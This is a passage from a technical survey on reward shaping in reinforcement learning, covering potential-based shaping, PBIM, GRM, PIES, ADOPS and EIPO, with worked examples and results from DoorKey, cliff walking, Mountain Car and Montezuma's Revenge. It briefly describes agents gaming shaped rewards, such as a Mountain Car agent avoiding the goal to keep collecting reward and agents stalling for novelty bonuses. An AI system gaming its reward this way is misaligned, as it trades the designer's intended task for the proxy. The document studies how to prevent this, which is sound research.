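When the agent leaves a state, the bonus must subtract the same potential value that it used when the agent arrived, even if the potential has changed in between. Suppose room B's potential drops from 2 to 0.5 just after the agent enters. The bonus on the next step must be $0.9 \times 0.5 - 2 = -1.55$, and the bonus on each later step is -0.05, which again gives a total of zero. A program that recomputes both terms with the new potential would give a bonus of only -0.05 on every step from the second on. Room B would then be worth 1.35, and the agent would prefer it. Lidayan and colleagues point out that Devlin and Kudenko's proof doesn't cover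 episodes that end, so a changing potential needs Grześ's correction too.

When a potential depends on the action as well as the state, the leftover term differs between actions. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) corrected for this by adding the potential back to the Q-values whenever the agent chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) later proposed a scheme meant to turn any ordinary reward function into a potential over actions, but Behboudian and colleagues (2022) proved that it protects only the first action of an episode.

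### How much a potential can help

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but not how quickly the agent learns it. For one large family of algorithms, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows exactly what shaping contributes.

Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step it moves the entry for the action just taken toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Wiewiora compared two such learners. One starts from a table $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. With $\Delta Q$ for the change in an entry since the start, the error that drives the update is, for both learners,

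$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q_0(s',a') + \Delta Q(s',a')\big] - Q_0(s,a) - \Delta Q(s,a)$$

The first learner gets the two potentials from its reward and the second gets them from its starting table. If both have the same experiences, their first updates are equal, and by induction so are all later ones. The two tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Any selection rule that depends only on differences between action values, including the greedy rule and the usual ways of adding random exploration, will therefore behave identically for both learners.

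For these learners, a fixed potential helps exactly as much as a better first guess. The ideal potential is the task's optimal value function, which makes the shaped value zero in every state and leaves almost nothing to learn. A designer who had that function would not need to train an agent, but rough guesses can still be useful. In Ng and colleagues' gridworld tests, where a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, a potential based on the estimated number of steps to the goal sped up learning.

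A poor guess can slow learning greatly. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, Q-learning may need a number of steps exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal if the starting values are too low. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, a polynomial number is enough. A potential can put a learner in either case without breaking the invariance theorem. According to Bahrpeyma, there is still much less theory about when shaping makes a task easier than about when it is safe.

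For small environments, Wiewiora advises skipping shaping and filling in the table directly. That is harder with a neural network, which has no entries to fill in, so shaping remains a convenient way to supply prior knowledge. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the equivalence also fails for potentials that change during training.

### Turning a novelty bonus into a difference of potentials

A novelty bonus doesn't have the form that Ng and colleagues require. RND's bonus depends on everything its predictor has trained on, so it doesn't assign each state a fixed number. The bonus is also never negative, so the agent never loses any of the bonus it has collected.

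Forbes and colleagues noticed that any bonus is nevertheless a difference of potentials if we are liberal about what a potential may depend on. Let $F_t$ be the bonus at step $t$ and $U_t$ the discounted total of the bonuses from step $t$ to the end of the episode. Then

$$F_t = U_t - \gamma\,U_{t+1}$$

which is the shaping formula with $\Phi_t = -U_t$. The difficulty is that this potential depends on what the agent does next. The sum telescopes as before, but what remains is $U_0$, the entire bonus, and the agent can raise it by behaving differently.

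Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), changes the potential at the end of the episode so that the remainder is zero. In an episode of $N$ steps, the agent gets its bonuses as usual until the last step, where it receives

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}$$

This takes back every earlier bonus, scaled up to offset the discounting since the agent received it. The agent doesn't need to know $U_t$ in advance, because the program only uses bonuses it has already given. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on later actions. RND meets this condition, but empowerment, which rewards the agent for the influence its future actions could have, does not.

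The penalty comes late on purpose. An agent with perfect value estimates would gain nothing by chasing the bonus, but a learning agent chases it, and so explores, until its estimates take the penalty into account. But reaching the goal usually ends the episode, so the penalty arrives with the success, and the agent may at first learn that places near the goal are bad. To counter this, Forbes and colleagues also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus from every step before the last so that the added reward averages about zero on both the ordinary steps and the final one.

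The size of the penalty is a more serious problem for long episodes. The first bonus is multiplied by $1/\gamma^{N-1}$, which is about 23,000 for a discount of 0.99 and 1,000 steps. If the bonus were 1 on every step, the final penalty would be about 2.3 million. Discounted to the start of the episode, the penalty is only about 100, the same as the bonuses it cancels, but the agent's value network also has to predict returns from states near the end, where the penalty is barely discounted. Normalising helps on average, but a single unusual early bonus is still multiplied by up to about 23,000.

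Generalised reward matching (GRM), which Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, lets the designer choose when each bonus is repaid. A matching function $m_{t,i}$ gives the share of the bonus from step $i$ that the agent repays at step $t$:

$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^{\,i-t} F_i\, m_{t,i}$$

The optimal policies stay the same under two conditions, again provided that bonuses don't depend on later actions. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, so that the whole bonus is cancelled exactly once. And $m_{t,i}$ must be zero whenever $i > t$, so that no bonus is cancelled before the agent receives it. Cancelling everything at the last step gives PBIM. Cancelling each bonus as soon as the agent receives it gives a reward of zero, which preserves the optimal policies but is useless. Forbes and colleagues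 also proved that every potential-based reward satisfying their condition for preserving the optimal policies can be written in this form.

They tested a simple family in which the agent repays each bonus after a delay of $D$ steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. This gets rid of the exploding factor. With $D = 10$ and a discount of 0.99, no bonus grows by more than about 11% before the agent repays it. Here is what an agent in room B would receive in a five-step episode, at a discount of 0.9 and with a bonus of 0.3:

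| Scheme | Step 1 | Steps 2 to 4, each | Step 5 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.23 |
| Potential of 2, set to 0 at the end | 1.80 | -0.20 | -2.00 | 0 |
| PBIM | 0.30 | 0.30 | -1.57 | 0 |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 0.30 | -0.03 | -0.33 | 0 |

Only the plain bonus makes room B more attractive than path A. The other schemes have the same optimal policy but differ in what the agent experiences while learning it.

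### DoorKey and the cliff

Those differences mattered a good deal in training. In the DoorKey environment, an agent on an 8-by-8 grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, seeing at most a 7-by-7 area in front of it. The task reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and episodes last at most 640 steps. Forbes and colleagues trained PPO agents with memory for 10 million steps, using a bonus of $\alpha/n(s)$, where $n(s)$ counts visits to a position within the episode, separately with and without the key.

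They varied $\alpha$ and the discount to control how often the bonus makes stalling worthwhile. By their estimate, an agent that stalls for one step on a tile already visited $n$ times loses $1-\gamma$ and gains $\alpha/(n+1)$. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and a discount of 0.99, it loses 0.01 and gains at most 0.0025. With $\alpha = 0.025$ and a discount of 0.995, it loses 0.005 and gains 0.0125 on a tile visited once, and stalling stays worthwhile on tiles visited up to three times.

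The table gives the millions of steps each agent needed to converge and the average length of its episodes afterwards. Shorter episodes are better.

| Reward scheme | Weak bonus, discount 0.99: steps to converge | Episode length | Strong bonus, discount 0.995: steps to converge | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 | 35.9 | never | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
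| PBIM | 2.29 | 37.1 | never | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay of 10 | 1.01 | 37.4 | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| GRM, delay of 10, normalised | 1.85 | 36.8 | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 5.39 | 36.2 | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| GRM, delay of 1, normalised | 8.71 | 36.9 | 1.67 | 37.5 |

Without any bonus, the agent hardly ever reached the goal. With the strong bonus in its plain form, it learned to reach the goal but took 62 steps, while the best agents took fewer than 38. With GRM and a delay of 10, the agent avoided the extra steps and learned about five times as fast as with the plain bonus.

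PBIM has the same guarantee but did worse. With its plain version, the agent never learned the task under the strong bonus. With the normalised version, it settled at about 51 steps, which is far from optimal. These results are consistent with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee what PPO will find in 10 million steps.

With a delay of 1, the agent's net reward on most steps is a small penalty proportional to the bonus, because successive bonuses tend to be nearly equal. The penalty is largest in the least familiar places. Normalising turns it into a small reward for staying where the bonus is below average. The agent has to unlearn either incentive, and under the weak bonus both versions took longer to converge than an agent with no bonus. At a third setting, with $\alpha = 0.02$ and a discount of 0.995, the unnormalised version never converged.

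Forbes and colleagues report the spread among 16 parallel processes, which doesn't show how much convergence times would vary between training runs. The environments are also a weak test of the exploding penalty. In a solved DoorKey episode of about 37 steps, the factor on the first bonus is only 1.4.

Forbes and colleagues used cliff walking to test whether a conversion can neutralise a bad bonus. An agent walks along a cliff edge to a goal 13 moves away, and receives 100 for reaching the goal, -100 for falling and -1 for any other move. Ordinary Q-learning solves this easily. They added an RND bonus, multiplied it by 1,000 and slowed the predictor's learning so that the bonus would not fade. Over ten runs, the agent without a bonus found the best route in about 500 episodes, and the normalised conversions took about as long. The agent with the raw RND bonus needed around 4,000 episodes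 to earn similar rewards. In final tests without random moves, only the agents with no bonus and those with a GRM delay of 1 took the shortest route in every run.

Forbes and colleagues found a starker contrast in their earlier paper, where neither raw RND nor unnormalised PBIM ever reached the goal. That experiment ran for 4,000 episodes instead of 5,000 and reduced the agent's random exploration much more slowly, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

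There is only weak evidence that conversion speeds up learning on a longer cliff. In the earlier paper, normalised PBIM earned significantly higher returns than no bonus on a grid 50 columns wide, although every agent still averaged below -100. In the later paper, with the same reported settings, all eight kinds of agent, including the one with no bonus, ended up within about a step of the shortest route.

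### Potentials over everything the agent has seen

PBIM and GRM subtract the agent's novelty bonuses within the same episode. But an agent that explores a new room still knows about it when the next episode starts. Lidayan and colleagues developed a theory that allows a bonus for such knowledge to remain after the episode ends.

The setting is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. At the start, the agent knows how likely each possible environment is, but not which one it is in. Its state consists of its physical position and the full history of its observations, actions and rewards. A learning algorithm chooses actions based on past experience, so it is a policy in this larger process, and the best policy optimally balances exploring and collecting reward.

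The value of such a state is the return an ideal learner could expect from the physical position if it had learned nothing yet, plus the extra return that its history makes possible. A history full of television static contains plenty of information but adds no value, because none of it helps the agent earn more. Searching an empty corner of a maze does add value, because it narrows down where the reward can be.

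A potential in this process is a function $\phi(h)$ of the history, so it can reflect what the agent has learned as well as where it is. The shaping reward is $\gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$. The sum telescopes as before, so Lidayan and colleagues obtain the same theorem for learning algorithms. Shaping of this form, and no other, guarantees in every such process that the best learning algorithm for the shaped reward is also the best for the real one.

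This guarantee is useful in meta-learning, where an outer training process adjusts a learning algorithm and scores it by the reward it collects while it learns. In one experiment, the algorithm had ten pulls on two slot-machine arms, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The outer process tended to produce algorithms that explored too much at first, so Lidayan and colleagues set the potential to the number of pulls on whichever arm paid out first. Over ten runs, this produced good algorithms sooner and did not stop them from becoming optimal. Adding the same count directly to the reward as a bonus permanently harmed the algorithms, because it made it worthwhile to keep pulling the bad arm whenever that arm happened to pay out first.

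The exact guarantee relies on the leftover term vanishing over a long lifetime. If an algorithm is optimal over only $k$ steps of the shaped problem, its loss over those steps can be as much as $2\gamma^k\phi_{\max}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the potential. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\phi_{\max} = 1$, this bound is 0.013 for 500 steps and 1.8 for ten.

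In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer instead wants a good policy for a single episode, and what the agent picked up during training no longer counts. The bonuses summed over an episode leave a term in $\phi$ that depends on the policy, so the exact guarantee fails. Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for potentials that are bounded and never decrease during training. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a training step $H$ after which every policy that is optimal for the shaped reward has a task return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. This holds because such a potential can rise by $\varepsilon$ or more only a limited number of times, and after the last such rise it can't give any policy an advantage that large. The theorem puts no upper limit on $H$, so a designer can't use it to tell whether a given training run is long enough.

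Lidayan and colleagues reject PBIM's approach of cancelling all the bonuses at the end of an episode. They consider it inappropriate for a potential meant to measure the value of information, because it treats whatever the agent learned as worthless from then on. Keeping the credit for that learning means giving up the exact guarantee that PBIM has from the first episode.

An example with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward (of 10), shows how the weaker guarantee works. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried so far. At a discount of 0.9, an agent that has tried $k$ levers receives a shaping reward of $0.9 - 0.1k$ for trying a new one and $-0.1k$ for pulling an old one. Trying a new lever therefore always adds 0.9 more than pulling an old one, until no new levers are left and every pull gets the same shaping reward. In 32 runs, agents with this potential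 tried more levers than agents relying on random exploration and still settled on the right one. Agents given a bonus for varied behaviour, equal to ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls, kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others indefinitely.

The Mountain Car environment compares three uses of the same hint. A car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other, and it loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO agents with ten runs per scheme:

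- Rewarding the car's distance from the valley floor got it further uphill early on, but it then learned to avoid the goal in order to keep collecting the reward.
- Using the current distance as an ordinary potential removed this incentive but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car pays back its reward as soon as it rolls downhill.
- Using the greatest distance so far in training, smoothed over time, got the car to explore further and reach the goal sooner, without the reward hacking.

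The last potential depends on history, so the original theorem does not cover it. Someone also had to devise it for this particular task.

Curiosity bonuses need more rewriting because prediction error can rise as well as fall. Lidayan and colleagues propose splitting such a bonus into two potentials. An ordinary state potential, equal to the prediction error of a frozen network, draws the agent toward unfamiliar states. A history potential, equal to the best accuracy the learned model has reached so far on a fixed set of test transitions, rewards real improvement in the model. A noisy television can't raise that accuracy without limit, and even if the frozen network's error is high in front of the screen, an agent that stays there gains nothing overall. The designer can occasionally replace the frozen network and the test set to keep exploration going, but only between training updates,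 because a change during an episode would break the cancellation.

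## Correcting or fading the bonus during training

PBIM and GRM alter the bonus from the first step of training, and in DoorKey some of these conversions made agents learn more slowly than they did with no bonus. A designer can instead leave the bonus as it is while the agent explores and still remove its influence on the final policy. The designer can either fade the bonus to zero on a schedule or keep it throughout training but correct it wherever it would outweigh the task reward in the agent's choice between two actions.

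### Fading the bonus to zero

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent keeps two tables of values. It learns $Q_E$ from the task reward alone and $Q_I$ from the bonus alone, and combines them only when it picks an action:

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q_E(s,a) + \xi_e\, Q_I(s,a)\,\big], \qquad \xi_1 = 1, \quad \xi_{e+1} = \max\!\big(0,\ \xi_e - \tfrac{1}{C}\big)$$

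Here $e$ is the episode number, and the fade lasts $C$ episodes. Once $\xi$ reaches zero, the agent chooses actions using only the task table.

A bonus of 0.2 per step gives room B a value of 2 in the bonus table, while path A has a value of 0.9 in the task table. Cutting each episode off after a few hundred steps barely changes these values. The agent prefers B as long as $2\xi > 0.9$. If $C$ is 100, the weight $\xi$ falls by 0.01 per episode, so the agent switches to A after 56 episodes, provided it has learned A's value through random exploration by then.

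PIES keeps the task table separate, so the table never contains any bonus and the agent has none to unlearn when the bonus ends. A single table trained on both rewards would still hold a value of about 2 for room B at that point, and the agent would have to spend more time in the room to unlearn it. However, the task table still reflects the biased behaviour of the agent that filled it in.

Behboudian and colleagues arrived at this design after trying to repair an older scheme by Harutyunyan and colleagues, which turns arbitrary advice into a changing potential over actions. They tested the older scheme on a two-by-two grid with advice that gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best route, even with more random exploration. They fixed this by adding the current potential back whenever the agent chose an action, but agents with good advice then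 learned more slowly than agents with no advice. This happened because the repair added back the latest potential, while the earlier rewards had used older ones. With positive advice, the potentials kept becoming more negative, so the repair discouraged the moves that the advice recommended.

With PIES, the agent found the best route despite the bad advice and learned somewhat faster with good advice. It also learned faster than an agent without advice when balancing a pole on a cart and on a 20-by-20 grid, where the advice was to move right or down.

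These tests favored PIES in two ways. First, Behboudian and colleagues chose the length of the fade separately for each kind of advice, and on the small grid the best values were 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good. A designer who doesn't know whether a bonus is good can't choose this way. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism of the fixed schedule, which can waste training time on bad advice and cut good advice short. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, adjusts the weight from measured task return. Second, an ordinary learner could solve the test tasks without any advice, so the agent didn't depend on the bonus when it disappeared. In a task where only the bonus leads the agent to the reward, an agent that hasn't found the reward by the end of the fade is back to random exploration.

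Bahrpeyma classifies PIES as exact only in the limit of training. This fits the example, where the agent's greedy choices earn no task reward for the first 55 episodes and the guarantee does not limit that loss. The classification also places PIES outside reward shaping proper, because PIES changes how the agent picks actions without changing the reward.

Fading can even break a bonus that was safe to begin with. Multiplying a potential-based bonus by a falling weight $w$ has the same flaw as recomputing both of its terms with a new potential: what the agent repays no longer matches what it received. Bahrpeyma avoids this by putting the weight inside the potential, so that the bonus is

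$$\gamma\, w_{k+1}\Phi(s') - w_k\Phi(s) \qquad \text{and not} \qquad w_k\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big]$$

If room B has a potential of 2 and the weight halves just after the agent enters, the second form leaves the agent with a net bonus of 0.9, while the first leaves it with none. Changing the weight only between episodes keeps the weighted potential fixed within each one, so this also works as long as the potential is zero at the end of each episode.

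### Correcting only the harmful part

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that let a designer keep a bonus without changing which policies are optimal. Policies that are optimal for the task must still tie with one another after the bonus is added, and any action that is worse than optimal for the task must remain so. The paper's method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), checks each action against these conditions and adjusts the bonus by just enough to meet them.

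The method needs two critics, which are learned estimates of future reward. One estimates task reward and the other estimates the bonus. This is no great burden, since the RND agent of Burda and colleagues already had separate estimates for the two. Let $V_E$ and $V_I$ be the current policy's values for the task reward and the bonus, and let $Q_E$ be an action's Q-value for the task reward alone. If the action earns an immediate bonus $F$ and leads to state $s'$, the total value of the action is $Q_E + F + \gamma V_I(s')$, compared with $V_E + V_I$ for carrying on as usual. The difference is

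$$D = V_E - Q_E + V_I - \gamma V_I(s') - F$$

ADOPS gives the agent $F + F_2$ in place of $F$, where

$$F_2 = \begin{cases} \min(0,\; D - \epsilon) & \text{if } Q_E < V_E \\ \max(0,\; D) & \text{if } Q_E \ge V_E \end{cases}$$

and $\epsilon$ is a very small positive number. The first line applies to actions that are worse for the task than the current policy. If the bonus makes such an action look as good or better, the correction pulls its total down to just below the current policy's. The second line applies to actions at least as good for the task. If a lack of bonus makes one look worse, the correction raises it to a tie. In all other cases the bonus stays as it was.

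At $c = 0.05$, for example, room B is worth 0.5 and path A is worth 0.9, so the bonus doesn't change which option is better. The correction is then zero whichever option the agent currently takes, and the agent keeps the full 0.5 bonus for exploring room B. PBIM would subtract that bonus by the end of the episode.

### Bonuses that no potential can express

The cancellation behind potential-based methods is enough to keep a bonus safe, but a bonus can be safe without it. In their proof, Forbes and colleagues use one such bonus, an auxiliary reward equal to the task reward. Adding it doubles every return, which preserves the ordering of all policies. No potential can produce this reward because its total depends on what the agent does, adding 0.9 on path A and nothing in room B. ADOPS leaves the reward unchanged because the reward never reverses a preference.

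This doesn't contradict the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, which applies only to a bonus that is fixed in advance and must be safe for every task reward. An auxiliary reward that copies the task reward changes with the task, and the ADOPS correction changes with the task critic's estimates.

ADOPS also allows episodes that never end and bonuses that depend on the agent's later actions, which PBIM and GRM do not. Allowing dependence on later actions matters for bonuses such as empowerment, which the conversion proofs exclude. However, the guarantee for ADOPS depends on how accurate the critics' estimates are and on where training converges.

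### Why the proof needs stable policies

With $c = 0.2$, the choice between A and B shows how the correction depends on the agent's current policy. Without a correction, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 2. Suppose both critics are exact and the bonus critic estimates the uncorrected bonus.

| Agent's current choice | Correction to A | A's corrected total | Correction to B | B's corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
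| Always B | +1.1 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| A or B with equal probability | +0.55 | 1.45 | $-0.55-\epsilon$ | $1.45-\epsilon$ |
| Always A | 0 | 0.9 | $-1.1-\epsilon$ | $0.9-\epsilon$ |

An agent that always chooses B has $V_E = 0$ and $V_I = 2$. Path A is better for the task but brings no bonus, so the second line of the formula gives it $0 - 0.9 + 2 = 1.1$. Adding A's task reward of 0.9 makes its total 2.0, the same as B's, so the agent has no reason to prefer either one.

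For an agent that always chooses A, the values are $V_E = 0.9$ and $V_I = 0$. Room B is worse for the task, so the first line applies and gives a correction of $0.9 - 1.8 - 0.2 - \epsilon = -1.1 - \epsilon$. This lowers room B's value to just below 0.9, so the agent stays on path A.

Forbes and colleagues therefore assume that the agent follows only stable policies once training has converged. Always choosing B is unstable because even a slight drift toward A raises the agent's expected task reward above zero. B is then worse than the current policy by the task critic's estimate, and A becomes the better choice. Always choosing A is stable because any drift toward B is a loss.

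The importance of this assumption depends on the training algorithm. In the example, A's lead over B is never more than $\epsilon$, so a real agent with noisy estimates could stay near the tie for a long time. Bahrpeyma, who gives ADOPS the strongest class of guarantee, notes that the assumption is itself a claim about the implementation. It also matters that the algorithm compares actions under one policy at a time, because a search method that scored whole policies by their corrected returns would still choose room B (2.0) over path A (0.9).

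Forbes and colleagues first derive an ideal version of the formula that avoids the tie. It replaces the current policy's values with those of an optimal policy, and $V_I$ with the largest bonus obtainable while behaving optimally for the task. In the example, this version puts room B just below 0.9, even for an agent that currently chooses B. But it requires knowing the optimal values in advance.

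### What the task critic has to know first

The correction can protect a task reward only if the critic has learned to predict it. Suppose an agent is heading down path A by chance and has never reached the reward at the end. Its task critic assigns 0 to both path A and room B, so B doesn't count as worse for the task and the correction is zero. With the bonus included, room B is worth 2 and path A is worth 0, so the agent goes to room B. At this stage the agent is following the bonus, and it finds the task reward only if the bonus leads there.

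Small errors in the critic can do the opposite and remove the bonus too early. Suppose the same critic, before it has learned anything about the task, rates path A at 0.01 and room B at 0. B then counts as worse for the task, and ADOPS lowers B's total from 2 to just below 0.01, so an arbitrary error of 0.01 cancels almost the whole incentive to explore. A neural network's outputs are full of such errors at the start of training, and in a game with rare rewards they may persist for a long time.

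Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that phases the correction in as the critics improve, which they call action-dependent optimality-preserving explicit shaping (ADOPES). It borrows the schedule from PIES but applies it to the correction instead of the bonus:

$$F' = F + \beta_t F_2, \qquad \beta_t \text{ rising from 0 to 1}$$

The agent begins with the plain bonus and ends with the fully corrected one. As with PIES, the designer has to choose a schedule, but a poor choice does less harm because the agent never loses the whole bonus at a fixed point in training.

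### The comparison on Montezuma's Revenge

Earlier tests of PBIM, GRM and PIES used small environments, most of which could be solved without a bonus. Forbes and colleagues compared the methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents struggle to earn any task reward consistently without a bonus. Every agent used the RND bonus.

| Scheme | Runs | Task reward compared with plain RND | Compared with PIES |
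|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RND | 20 | – | – |
| PBIM, plain and normalised | 1 each | None earned | – |
| GRM, plain | 10 | Lower, $p = 0.031$ | – |
| GRM, normalised | 10 | Lower, $p = 0.009$ | – |
| PIES | 20 | Good at first, then fell as the bonus faded | – |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher on average | Higher, $p = 0.000044$ |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher, $p = 0.038$ | Higher, $p = 0.0000024$ |
| ADOPES, starting with half the bonus | 20 | Higher on average | Higher, $p = 0.000064$ |

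One run per version would normally be too little to judge PBIM, but the researchers traced its failure to an exploding final penalty that pushed the agent's action probabilities to their extremes. More runs would probably fail in the same way. GRM avoids the worst of this problem, and its lower scores are more informative because both versions preserve the optimal policy in theory and still did worse than a bonus without that guarantee.

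The PIES schedule reduced the bonus to zero exactly halfway through training. The agent's performance dropped quickly as that point approached and never recovered. Forbes and colleagues conclude that PIES can preserve the optimal policy or benefit from the bonus, but not both at once. This fits their experiments, but they tested only one fade, and an agent with a longer one might have learned enough to continue performing well without the bonus. The very small $p$-values against PIES need the same caution, because PIES agents spent the second half of training without a bonus in a game that is known to need one. The gap therefore mostly shows that the bonus was still useful, and is weaker evidence on whether the ADOPS correction was the right one.

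The comparison with plain RND is the better test of the correction, and its evidence is weak. All three versions of ADOPS had higher averages than RND, but only ADOPES's lead had a reported $p$-value below 0.05. A simple adjustment for comparing three versions with RND multiplies that value by three, to about 0.11, which is not significant by the usual standard.

The weight of the bonus is another possible explanation for ADOPES's lead. PIES did well early on, and Forbes and colleagues attribute this to the fade passing through weights that suited the game better than the starting one. They added the half-strength version of ADOPES to capture that benefit. If the starting weight was too high for plain RND, some of ADOPES's lead may come from reducing the bonus, which a designer could also do by tuning $\lambda$.

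The theory covers any bonus, but the experiment used only RND in one game. RND's bonus doesn't depend on the agent's later actions, so the results don't test the wider class of bonuses that ADOPS allows and GRM doesn't. A higher score also doesn't show that an agent reached an optimal policy, or even a stable one. Still, of the schemes with a proof of policy invariance, only the ADOPS family kept the benefit of the bonus to the end of training in this experiment, which is useful to know when choosing a method for a long task with sparse rewards.

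## Requiring the policy to match a reference on task return

PIES fades the bonus on a fixed schedule, and ADOPS uses a task critic to correct it action by action. A designer can also leave the bonus unchanged and require the policy as a whole to achieve at least the task return of a reference policy. How much protection this gives depends on the reference. Chen and colleagues' extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO) compares the agent with a policy trained on the task reward alone. Heuristic-enhanced policy optimisation (HEPO), a later method by some of the same researchers, compares it with a policy trained on the auxiliary reward alone.

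### The optimality constraint

EIPO starts from the strictest possible reference, the highest task return that any policy can achieve:

$$\max_{\pi} J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

No policy can exceed the maximum, so "equal to" means the same here as "at least". Nobody knows the maximum before training, so Chen and colleagues move the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\alpha$:

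$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \Big[\, J_{E+I}(\pi) + \alpha\big(J_E(\pi) - \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')\big) \Big]$$

If the policy falls short of the maximum, the difference in the inner brackets is negative, and a larger $\alpha$ lowers the total. The outer minimisation therefore raises $\alpha$ until the policy can no longer get a higher total by falling short. For any fixed $\alpha$, the agent is trained in the ordinary way on the reward $(1+\alpha)\,r^E + \lambda r^I$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

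The derivative of the objective with respect to $\alpha$ is just the gap in task return. With $\pi_E$ for the task-only policy as trained so far and $\beta$ for a step size, gradient descent gives the update

$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\ \alpha - \beta\,[\,J_E(\pi) - J_E(\pi_E)\,]\big)$$

Taken literally, the constraint allows only policies with the highest possible task return, so the bonus can only break ties among them. In the choice between path A and room B, only path A qualifies, however large the bonus is. An agent that could solve the constrained problem exactly could also earn the same task return without a bonus. Any benefit from EIPO must therefore come during training, from the states the bonus leads the agent to visit while both policies are still poor.

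### How the multiplier moves between A and B

With $c = 0.2$, room B is worth 2, and any multiplier above about 1.22 makes the agent choose path A again. A looser constraint is harder to enforce with a multiplier. Suppose the required task return is only 0.45. An agent that enters room B with probability $p$ has a task return of $0.9(1-p)$, so $p$ can be at most 0.5. Its mixed return, $0.9 + 1.1p$, rises with $p$, so the best permitted policy is an even mixture of A and B. But no multiplier makes this mixture better than every other policy. Below about 1.22 the agent does best by always choosing B, above that value it does best by always choosing A, and at the threshold all mixtures tie.

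Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show the same difficulty in a monitoring task. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that it learns to. They prove that if the multiplier keeps adjusting, the agent's behaviour still satisfies the constraints on average over time and comes close to the best possible return. In the example, an agent that responds perfectly to each new $\alpha$ would alternate between paths A and B. On A its task return is 0.9, which is 0.45 above the requirement, so $\alpha$ falls and the agent switches to B. On B its task return is 0, which is 0.45 below the requirement, so $\alpha$ rises by the same amount and the agent switches back. The average task return is 0.45 as required, but the policy in place when training stops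 has a task return of either 0.9 or 0.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by giving the policy the multiplier as an extra input and continuing to update the multiplier while the agent is in use. Their theorem assumes that some policy exceeds the required return by some margin. EIPO requires the maximum task return, which no policy can exceed, so the theorem does not cover EIPO's constraint as written.

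An agent that learns gradually can also swing back and forth. Let $q$ be the probability of choosing path A, and suppose that $q$ and $\alpha$ both change continuously in proportion to their gradients:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = 0.9(1+\alpha) - 2 = 0.9\,(\alpha - 1.22), \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \beta\,(0.45 - 0.9q)$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{d^2q}{dt^2} = -0.81\,\beta\,(q - 0.5)$$

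which is the equation for a weight on a frictionless spring. Unless $q$ runs into 0 or 1, it swings around 0.5 forever, and $\alpha$ swings with it a quarter of a cycle out of step.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed this quarter-cycle shift when they trained a simulated robot with a limit on hazardous behaviour. The usual update makes the multiplier a running total of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. Stooke et al. added a term proportional to the current violation and another that depends on how quickly the violation is changing. In the example, with $K(0.45 - 0.9q)$ added to $\alpha$, the right-hand side of the spring equation gains the term $-0.81K\,\frac{dq}{dt}$, which acts as friction, and $q$ settles at 0.5. On the robot, the added terms damped the oscillations and greatly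 reduced violations.

*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) also warns that popular techniques for ordinary minimisation can make the overshoot worse.

EIPO has no such damping, but it changes the multiplier slowly, which has some theoretical support. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that multiplier updates bring the solution within some distance of the optimum. That distance depends on how flexible the policy network is and how nearly the agent solves the problem for each multiplier. A slow multiplier gives the policy time to adapt to each value, but the agent can also spend a long time pursuing the bonus before the constraint has any effect.

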